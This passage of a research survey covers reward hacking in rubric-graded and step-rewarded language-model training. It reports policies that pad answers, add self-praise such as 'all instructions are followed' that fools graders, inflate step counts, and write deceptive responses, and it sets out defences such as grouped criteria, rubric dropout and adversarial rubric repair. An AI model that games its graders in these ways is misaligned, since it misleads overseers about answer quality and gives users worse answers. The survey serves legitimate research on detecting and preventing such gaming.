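The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and wrote a sentence about what the training grader had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into three main types. One rubric criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The last column gives invented answers that could wrongly earn credit for it.

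| Error | Share | Answer that could wrongly earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a half-met criterion | 36.0% | Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass. |
| Crediting unstated content | 34.6% | Mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy. (The grader infers the reason.) |
| Matching too loosely, often on topic alone | 29.4% | Blood volume rises in pregnancy. |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and stayed stable across fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of rubric grading. The method may exaggerate the similarity, though, because one model described all the errors and had to do so without mentioning their content.

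Rubric writers can try to prevent half-met criteria by splitting each two-part criterion in two. The instructions for writing RubricHub's rubrics already included this step, but a third of the errors still involved a missing part.

### Planting a bias in the grader

Wrongly credited criteria show that a grader has weaknesses, but not when a policy will find a particular one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied the timing in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using CHERRL, a training setup with a weakness they plant themselves. One model grades each answer against the rubric. A second adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a chosen feature, which can be certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. They record the first model's score separately to track the quality of the answers.

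Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench. They counted exploitation as starting at the first step where the gap between the biased and clean rewards and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

Six of the eight runs showed exploitation. The exceptions were the run with a bonus for blessings on the instruction-following tasks and the run with a bonus for layout on HealthBench. On the instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at step 116 for the favoured words, step 301 for layout and step 478 for self-praise. On HealthBench, it began between steps 68 and 460. Stopping the runs at step 400 would therefore have hidden weaknesses that appeared within the next 80 steps.

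The timing seems to depend on whether the feature already tends to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio:

odds that a good answer has the feature ÷ odds that a poor answer has it

For example, if 10% of good answers and 18% of poor ones contain self-praise, the ratio is about 0.5. Ordinary training makes self-praise rarer, so the bonus has fewer chances to reinforce it. The two runs with the latest onsets had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, while the three with the earliest had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09. Six runs is a small sample, but the explanation fits GRPO, which can only reinforce what the policy already writes.

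Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly, except for the layout bias. Qwen3-4B could produce that layout in only 66% of attempts even when asked for it directly. Self-praise did the most damage. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. The bonus was artificially large and consistent, so these results provide little evidence about how fast policies exploit graders' natural biases.

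### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no second grader, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric included in its instructions. A program then computes the probability that the policy assigns to each token of these answers, with the rubric in view and without it:

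gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

If the averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy, given only the question, becomes more likely to write what it would write if it could see the rubric.

Answers written with the rubric in view make a good target. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training against the weak grader never raised the panel's score for answers written without the rubric above 0.38.

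In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In the weak-grader runs, the gap stopped closing partway through training, with no sign of a problem in the training reward. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Longer answers don't explain the pattern, because answer length grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

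The gap measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric, so it can't warn that the rubric itself is incomplete.

### Higher rubric scores and lower ratings

To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The three panel models compared its answers to 500 questions with those of the untrained policy. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The same models also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

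| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A stronger grader reduces this loss but doesn't remove it. GPT-5.4 rated overall quality 2.26 points lower after training with the weak grader and 0.95 points lower after training with the strong one. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

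The instructions for rating without a rubric probably widened the difference. They listed conciseness as one of the five qualities to rate, and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. This favoured the untrained policy, whose answers were just over a third as long as the trained policy's. The loss was much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 and the untrained policy won 57% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

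### Criteria for what to include and what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics encourage long answers because they mostly reward including content. A *presence criterion* rewards an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, while an *absence criterion* rewards it for avoiding something, such as false medical statements. When a language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions, presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

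The imbalance is hard to avoid because nobody can list every possible error in advance. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which often require only a stock sentence. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

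The evidence linking presence criteria to worse answers is only correlational. Across checkpoints, as answers to the same question met more presence criteria, they also became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on a rebalanced rubric, and that experiment would test whether the imbalance causes the loss of quality.

Their data also suggest a less serious explanation for the fall in factual correctness. The correlation between the share of an answer's claims that were false and the number of presence criteria it met was almost zero (−0.01). But the rating scale uses the number of false claims rather than their share, so an answer with one or two gets a 5 and an answer with three or four gets a 3. A longer answer can therefore get a lower rating even if each claim is as reliable as before, though a patient who acts on one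 of the extra false claims is still worse off.

### Making up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation by keeping the criteria fixed and changing only how the verdicts are combined. In a weighted sum, an answer can compensate for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. One trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters. It failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral to a doctor not be buried in a long text.

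The incentive to exploit the rubric exists before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and graded them again. Adding the name of a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics. *Coverage* is the policy's ordinary HealthBench score. *Appropriateness* is its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on for judging whether an answer makes the right decision for the user. The training reward used neither set of criteria.

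| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In the grouped version, an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the policy nearly always gets the emergency decision wrong, it earns almost nothing for meeting the easy criteria in the same group. ProRubric, the paper's own method, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

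Grouping alone recovered about nine points of appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered only one. Removing ProRubric's cancelling conditions lowered appropriateness by about two points. In this experiment, how the criteria were combined mattered more than the missing prohibitions. A single score for the whole checklist did about as well as ProRubric, a comparison discussed in a later section.

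Neither explanation accounts for the whole loss, since even ProRubric left the policy 17 points below the untrained model. ProRubric still adds up points from different groups, and its answers were three times as long as the untrained model's. The loss also depends on the task. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing.

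### Criteria against self-praise

Self-praise, one of the biases planted in CHERRL, also arises on its own. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta, to follow complicated instructions. Early in their experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the grader accepted these claims as true.

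They added two criteria to every rubric. The first is that the response is clean, without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the second is that it is complete, with no cut-off final sentence. They also trained the grader on human verdicts, which raised its F1 score for agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728.

He et al. say the two criteria fully solved the problem, but they base this on reading answers from training with and without the criteria, and they give no counts. With the full method, the share of test answers that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, but this doesn't measure how much the two criteria contributed.

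Each criterion also mattered more than usual because the reward was all-or-nothing. If the reward were the average over ten criteria, a boast that failed one criterion but fooled the grader on two others would still raise it by 0.1. Training on the fraction of criteria met gave a test score of 53.6%, compared with 58.1% for the all-or-nothing reward. However, an answer passes the test only if it meets every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward.

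Criteria like these can only stop tricks that somebody has already noticed. A policy could learn to reassure the grader in some other way.

### Looking for loopholes before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such tricks before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model has written and repeats these steps for up to seven rounds:

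1. An attacking model writes a bad answer that should meet every criterion.
2. The grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that it has a serious defect.
3. A repairing model revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

For a question about the capital of France, for example, the original rubric requires only the name of the city. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also requires the correct location.

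The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score in 77.1% of comparisons, averaged over nine test sets. The figure was 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew longer, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

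Three small policies trained on 2,000 questions with these rubrics had the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The researchers call this indirect evidence against reward hacking, since better final answers don't show whether the policies had stopped exploiting the rubric. The attacking model may also miss loopholes that a policy finds over hundreds of training steps.

### Hiding the right answer from the grader

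Graders with access to the correct answer sometimes make errors by reading it into an incomplete response. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, developed at Huawei for questions about images, guards against this. If a criterion requires a definite value, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model copies the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model receives neither the image nor the correct value, so it can't fill in what the response leaves out.

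The researchers tested this on responses that should earn no credit. The table shows how often the grader gave credit anyway.

| Grader | Reasoning without a final answer | Response written to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Language model also makes the comparison | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| Language model sees the correct value | 15.7% | 22.4% |

All three graders were about 95% accurate on ordinary responses, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. Even the full method credited nearly a fifth of the deceptive responses.

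The method also reduces the reward to 0 if a response fails an essential criterion, so optional criteria can't make up for it. Policies trained this way scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 image benchmarks than policies rewarded only for the final answer. The final-answer reward used no rubric, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from making the rubric harder to exploit.

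### Leaving out criteria at random

The rubric can also change from step to step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random selection of criteria at each training step and compute the reward from the rest. All the answers to a question face the same criteria within a step, so GRPO can still compare them. The method needs no extra calls to the grader.

Randomly leaving out criteria makes the reward noisier for an answer that depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by meeting a criterion worth 4 points, and another leads by meeting four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The researchers hope the policy will then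 learn narrow tricks more slowly than broad improvements, though they offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade answers to two other sets of questions. These are Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the late average covering steps 400 to 600:

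| Criteria left out | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout, which leaves out some of the rubric's criteria, slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. The smaller models also gained from dropout, by up to 3.0 points in medicine and 5.3 in science, although the better dropout rate varied and one setting made no difference. Each condition had only one run.

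Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given better scores than the average scores late in training with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when nobody can tell where the peak is. A signal such as the self-internalization gap might locate it, but Yang and colleagues did not test the two together.

Random removal works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria cover the same requirement, removing each independently with a 50% chance removes the requirement only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it improved the late scores further in both fields and at all three model sizes. However, removing too many criteria can hurt, as in medicine, where removing 60% of them gave a slightly lower late score than using them all.

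POW3R, which takes the opposite approach and gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most, had a medical score of 27.0 late in training, compared with 28.2 for the unchanged rubric. The policy learns most from those criteria at each step, but they may also be the ones it is learning to exploit.

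## Rewarding each step of a mathematical solution

A grader can judge the criteria of a rubric in any order, but each step of a mathematical solution builds on the ones before it. The labelling instructions in *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) include an example in which a student has to work out how much to invest at 7% annual interest, compounded quarterly, to have $60,000 after five years. The first three of the solution's six steps choose the right formula, insert the numbers and rearrange it. The fourth gives 1.0175²⁰ as about 1.4191, when it is about 1.4148, and the solution ends with $42,354 instead of $42,409. The example marks the first three steps correct and the last three incorrect. The last step only rounds a number, and does so properly, but it is marked incorrect because the number is wrong.

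A *process reward* uses such verdicts to reward each step separately. A final-answer reward would only compare $42,354 with $42,409, which doesn't show where the solution went wrong.

### Where the step scores come from

A program has to split a solution into steps before each one can be rewarded. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) starts a new step at every blank line, while Rahman and colleagues train the policy to mark its steps with tags. In both cases, the policy's output determines how many steps the solution has.

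The grader, usually called a process reward model, learns from labelled steps. The PRM800K dataset contains about 800,000 steps labelled by people, but they cover only 12,000 problems. A cheaper method has a model continue the solution several times from each step and counts how often it reaches the known final answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step three but only one of eight succeeds after step four, step four is probably wrong. These labels estimate the chance of eventual success, which isn't quite the same as correctness, since a model can recover from an error or fail after a sound step.

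Rahman and colleagues had a model with 32 billion parameters judge each step 16 times and took the majority verdict, a method that needed neither human labels nor known answers. The majority verdict matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single judgement.

The resulting graders are far from reliable. The ProcessBench test measures whether a grader finds the earliest error in a wrong solution and accepts a correct one. Cheng and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter grader, trained on PRM800K, scored 57.5 out of 100, and Rahman and colleagues' best grader scored 67.5.

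Early work used step scores mainly to choose among solutions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the results. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared step graders with graders of whole solutions on school mathematics. The share of wrong final answers was almost the same whichever grader picked the solutions (14.1% and 14.8%), but the step grader cut reasoning errors from 4.4% to 3.5%. Lightman and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of a set of harder problems, then used step scores to choose among them, not as a reward for training GPT-4. The step grader's choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a grader of whole solutions.

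When a grader is used only to choose among solutions, a mistake affects just one answer, but in training the policy learns to write more of whatever the grader scored too high.

### Sum, mean and minimum

Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The policy then adds five trivial steps, such as restating the question or writing out 2 + 3 = 5, and each scores 0.95.

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
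|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| With five trivial steps | 6.75 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The solution is as wrong as before, but the sum of its step scores has more than tripled. Any step with a positive score raises the sum. A step raises the mean if it scores above the current mean, which is how filler claims raise factual precision. Extra steps can't raise the minimum, and they lower the product unless the grader gives them a perfect score.

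Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own reward and the rewards of all later steps, on the theory that an early decision is partly responsible for what follows. Cheng and colleagues show the effect of this on a nine-step solution from their training, in which the policy planned for three steps and then tried to solve the problem. The grader gave negative scores to incorrect steps. The last column shows the alternative that Cheng and colleagues propose.

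| Step | Score | Credit with summed rewards | Credit with weighted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (error) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (error) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (error) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

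Summing the rewards makes the planning more likely and the attempt to solve the problem less likely. The policy would have received a higher total reward by stopping after the third step, since the planning alone adds up to 2.71 and the whole solution to 2.54.

### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, makes the credit depend mainly on the worst step. It multiplies each step's score r by a weight before adding the scores up:

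weight = exp(−r/T) ÷ (sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps)

Low scores get large weights, and a smaller T brings the total closer to the minimum score. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the three-step solution above gets 0.201 and the padded one 0.203. The nine-step example uses T = 1, so its total is further from the minimum, but the first error still gets the largest penalty.

The experiments used three open Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, trained on about 8,000 competition problems. With summed rewards, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average over five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. When asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12, one trained model wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use but never calculated anything.

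With PURE, the same model trained stably for more than 200 steps and reached 49.3%, about the same as with a final-answer reward (48.3%). But every run that relied on step rewards alone eventually failed. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the step reward rose sharply from training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a polite remark looks like a harmless beginning. Using the minimum step reward probably adds to the problem, because after one harmless step, further steps can lower the minimum but not raise it.

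Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this collapse and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of the five-point lead over the final-answer reward comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 questions, where the combination scored 82.5% and the final-answer reward scored 60.0%. Averaged over the other four tests, the two methods differ by less than a point. The combination also did best with the other two models, by about three or four points, so it probably helps somewhat.

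Checking the final answer doesn't prevent every exploit, either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the policy began writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended with the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates, at step 365. They tried giving no reward to correct answers that a program flagged as repetitive, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

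### From 19 steps to 39

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward based partly on the share of correct steps:

0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × (1 if the grader accepts the whole solution, otherwise 0)

Under this reward, the policy split simple operations into more and more steps. One problem asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. At training step 80, the policy's solution reached the correct answer, 70, in 19 steps. At training step 270, its solution reached the same answer in 39 steps, including one for the statement that 17 in base b represents a number in base b.

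The gain from this *step inflation* is small for a single answer. If the grader rejects two of 19 steps but accepts the solution, the reward is 0.958. Adding 20 acceptable steps raises it to 0.979. But if the grader accepts all the answers to a prompt, their rewards differ only in the share of accepted steps. Rahman and colleagues' version of GRPO divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation, so even this small difference can produce a large advantage. This reward gave the lowest test accuracy of the four ways of using the grader that they compared.

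Another of their methods applied the whole answer's advantage to a step only when it agreed with the verdict on that step, so correct steps in failed solutions were not punished and wrong steps in successful ones were not rewarded. This method had the best accuracy of the four, averaging 44.0% over three tests, but without a penalty on the number of steps, it also inflated that number. As solutions grew longer, the grader had trouble following them and marked few steps as wrong.

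Dividing the rewards by the number of steps caused the opposite problem. The policy put its whole solution in a single pair of step tags, so one favourable verdict earned the full step reward. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar problem when they compared answers by their average reward per step, which penalized answers with more steps. Their policy stopped leaving blank lines between steps, so the grader had only one long step to score. In one such answer, the policy misplaced a corner of a triangle and found a length of √545, about 23.3, instead of 30.

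Having the grader give one verdict on the whole solution stops the policy from earning extra reward by splitting steps, but the policy can still exploit the grader in other ways. When Rahman and colleagues did this without strict rules on format, the policy failed a question about walking speeds, then appended a matrix multiplication that it could do, and the grader gave it full marks. Across the runs, accuracy on the assigned problems fell almost to zero until the researchers allowed only one answer and no text after it.

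With those rules, a policy trained on this single verdict averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained on rewards from known final answers. The grader checked every step in writing before giving its verdict, but the policy received no reward for individual steps. The result therefore supports checking solutions step by step, but doesn't show that steps should earn separate rewards.

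### Tying step rewards to the final answer

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary step rewards. The reward rose while accuracy fell, and the answers grew long and repetitive. In one example, the policy had to find the sum of the first nine terms of a sequence. It made an error near the end, restarted the solution, and then repeated "Let's solve the first 9 terms" until only fragments of the sentence remained.

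Their remedy, *conditional reward modelling*, changes what the grader predicts. For each step t, it estimates h(t), the probability that the solution goes wrong at this step if all earlier steps were right. The probability that a solution with T steps stays right to the end is then

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The reward for each step is the logarithm of its factor, log(1 − h(t)). The rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of the factors, and that product is the estimated chance of a correct final answer. If the three factors are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the rewards are −0.11, −0.11 and −1.61, and the estimated chance is 16%. Five trivial steps with factors of 0.95 would each lower the total by another 0.05. No reward can be above zero, so repeating steps cannot raise the total.

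The grader learns this from solutions labelled with their final result and, for wrong ones, the first error. It doesn't see the correct answer during the policy's training. Averaging Zhang and colleagues' results over six tests gives:

| Step reward | Used alone | Combined with a final-answer reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7% |
| Ordinary step scores | 36.9% | – |
| Weakest step (PURE) | 42.2% | 46.7% |
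| Conditional | 48.5% | 49.7% |

The ordering of the three step rewards fits the explanation, but the conditional reward's lead over the final-answer reward is less certain. Two of the tests have only 30 questions each. On one of them, adding the final-answer reward lowered the conditional method's score from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three questions. Without these two tests, the conditional reward leads the final-answer reward by 2.3 points instead of 4.9.

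The formula also doesn't guarantee that the policy will solve any problems. An answer that stops early has no later steps to get wrong, so the grader has to count a missing solution as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues didn't see the policy collapse into stopping early in their runs.

Two simpler remedies, which Liu and colleagues' survey credits to Gao and colleagues (2024), also stop extra steps from adding reward. One caps high step scores so that they can't accumulate. The other rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores. Adding up these differences cancels the scores in between, so a long run of equally good steps earns no more than a short one.

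### Reducing the weight of step rewards

A designer can also use step rewards early in training and then remove them. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this on agents that edit film trailers, not on mathematics. Their policy, Qwen3.5-9B, works over many turns, inspecting footage and calling tools before it delivers a result. One model scored each turn, and the reward for the result came from a different model, a program or both. The training signal was

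advantage of the result + λ × advantage of the turn

They either kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates or lowered it from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30.

| Training | Score | Tool calls per task | Cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Result only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed λ | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Decaying λ | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight on the turn scores, the agent kept gathering evidence that the turn grader scored highly, and often used up its budget before delivering anything. Turn scores kept rising as the quality of the results fell. Lowering the weight prevented most of this and kept some of the useful behavior, such as looking at more of the footage.

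Nearly all of the advantage over rewarding only the result came from the longest kind of task, which took the untrained agent 87 turns on average to complete. The score on those tasks rose from 0.201 to 0.293, while the average on the other three kinds rose from 0.559 to 0.568. Zhao and colleagues chose when to lower the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, so a designer without such a run would have to guess. A mathematical solution written in one pass is much shorter than these tasks and may benefit less.

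### Step rewards and final-answer rewards at equal cost

PURE matched the accuracy of final-answer training on one test in about 30% of the training steps. But each of those steps takes more computation because it also requires running a grader with seven billion parameters, and people had to label the data used to train that grader.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on school mathematics problems with written solutions. They used the same number of updates and the same number of answers per prompt for both kinds of reward. A program gave credit for each step whose calculation matched the written solution, and penalized answers with more than 1.5 times as many steps as that solution.

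| Weight of step reward / final-answer reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% / 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% / 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% / 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% / 100% | 53.8% |

The ten-point lead for step rewards is large, but it comes from an unusually favourable setting. There was no trained grader, which avoided both the expense of one and the risk that the policy would exploit its errors. The step reward also drew on a full worked solution to every problem, so the policy trained on it had more information than the other policy for the same amount of computation.

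The step-rewarded policy's better answers did not come with better reasoning. On 45 questions examined more closely, 22% of its solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% from the policy rewarded for final answers. Its solutions also differed more in length from the written solutions. The paper's abstract reports the opposite on both points.

Results with trained graders are less favourable. Liu and colleagues say the role of step rewards in reinforcement learning is still debated, and cite 2026 experiments with a method called PAPO, in which training on step scores alone led to reward hacking and collapse. Multiplying the step scores by the final-answer reward brought small and inconsistent gains.

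One possible reason is that GRPO already gets some information about steps from final answers. If several solutions to a prompt begin the same way, the share that reach the correct answer shows how promising that beginning was. A separate step grader helps only if it adds information beyond this, and its mistakes may outweigh what it adds.

PAPO limits the damage by using step scores only to rank solutions that reach the correct answer, so a well-written wrong solution gets no reward for its steps. But this safeguard requires a final answer that a program can check, which a proof doesn't have.

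## Graders for whole proofs written in ordinary language

A solution can reach the right answer without proving it. One competition problem asks for all polynomials P with leading coefficient 1 that satisfy

P(x) + P(1/x) = ½ × [P(x + 1/x) + P(x − 1/x)]

for every nonzero real x. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, had an experienced evaluator mark two small models' solutions out of 7. The first model tried a few small cases, guessed the pattern and gave the correct list of polynomials. It got 1 point. The second, which they had trained to write proofs, followed the official argument but overlooked a special case, so its list was incomplete. It got 4 points. A final-answer reward would have given the first solution full marks and the second nothing.

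Many proof problems have no final answer. For example, one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is to prove that, for any positive integers k and d, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d when n is odd and large enough.

A proof grader has to find the gaps in an argument, decide how much each one matters and turn that into a score. An example marking scheme in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) divides 7 points among four parts of a proof about the roots of a polynomial. A solution that stops after the second part gets at most 3 points, one with a flawed final part gets at most 5, and one with a minor omission loses 1.

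The first error in a proof can be less serious than a later one. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. Marking every step after the first error as wrong loses this distinction.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the grader that invents errors

DeepSeek published the best-known system of this kind, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error or a critical gap.

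The grader is a language model that receives the problem and the proof, without a reference solution. It lists the errors it finds and predicts the experts' score. If it follows the required format, its reward is

1 − |predicted score − expert score|

This reward doesn't depend on the list of errors. If a proof fails because it divides by a quantity that may be zero, the grader can instead list a valid induction as the error, predict 0 and still receive the full reward.

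Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the quality of the grader's analyses, and trained a *meta-verifier* to do the same by checking whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by this quality score, so a correct prediction based on invented errors gets little or no reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied the quality scores for training and also measured the improvement, so part of the gain may come from the grader learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

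Experiments by Kong and colleagues suggest that models grading proofs sometimes reject flawed ones for the wrong reasons, and that rewarding correct reasons helps somewhat. They tested eleven models as graders on 888 proofs. Counting a rejection only if the model gave a correct reason lowered the average share of flawed proofs rejected by 12.3 percentage points. They also trained a 35-billion-parameter grader with two different rewards. On 94 held-out proofs, it rejected 67.3% of the flawed ones when the reward covered only its verdicts, and 72.1% when the reward also covered its reasons.

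### Paying the proof writer for honesty

The policy in DeepSeekMath-V2 starts as a copy of the trained grader. It writes a proof, then assesses that proof and gives it a score. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. If the format is right, the reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of the self-assessment

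The proof score comes from the grader, which also rates the quality of the self-assessment. The table assumes that this quality is 1 whenever the two scores match.

| Grader's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When the policy writes a wrong proof, it receives a reward of 0.24 for marking the proof as wrong and nothing for marking it as perfect. Repairing the proof brings a far larger reward, which encourages the policy to look for errors before it finishes.

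However, the formula does not reward a policy for stating its exact confidence. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 1 with probability p and a score of 0 otherwise. Claiming 1 earns p on average, and claiming 0 earns 0.24 + 0.52p. Claiming 1 earns more whenever p is above 0.5, so a policy that is 60% sure does best to call its proof perfect. Under the logarithmic rule for confidence scores described earlier, it would do best to state 60%.

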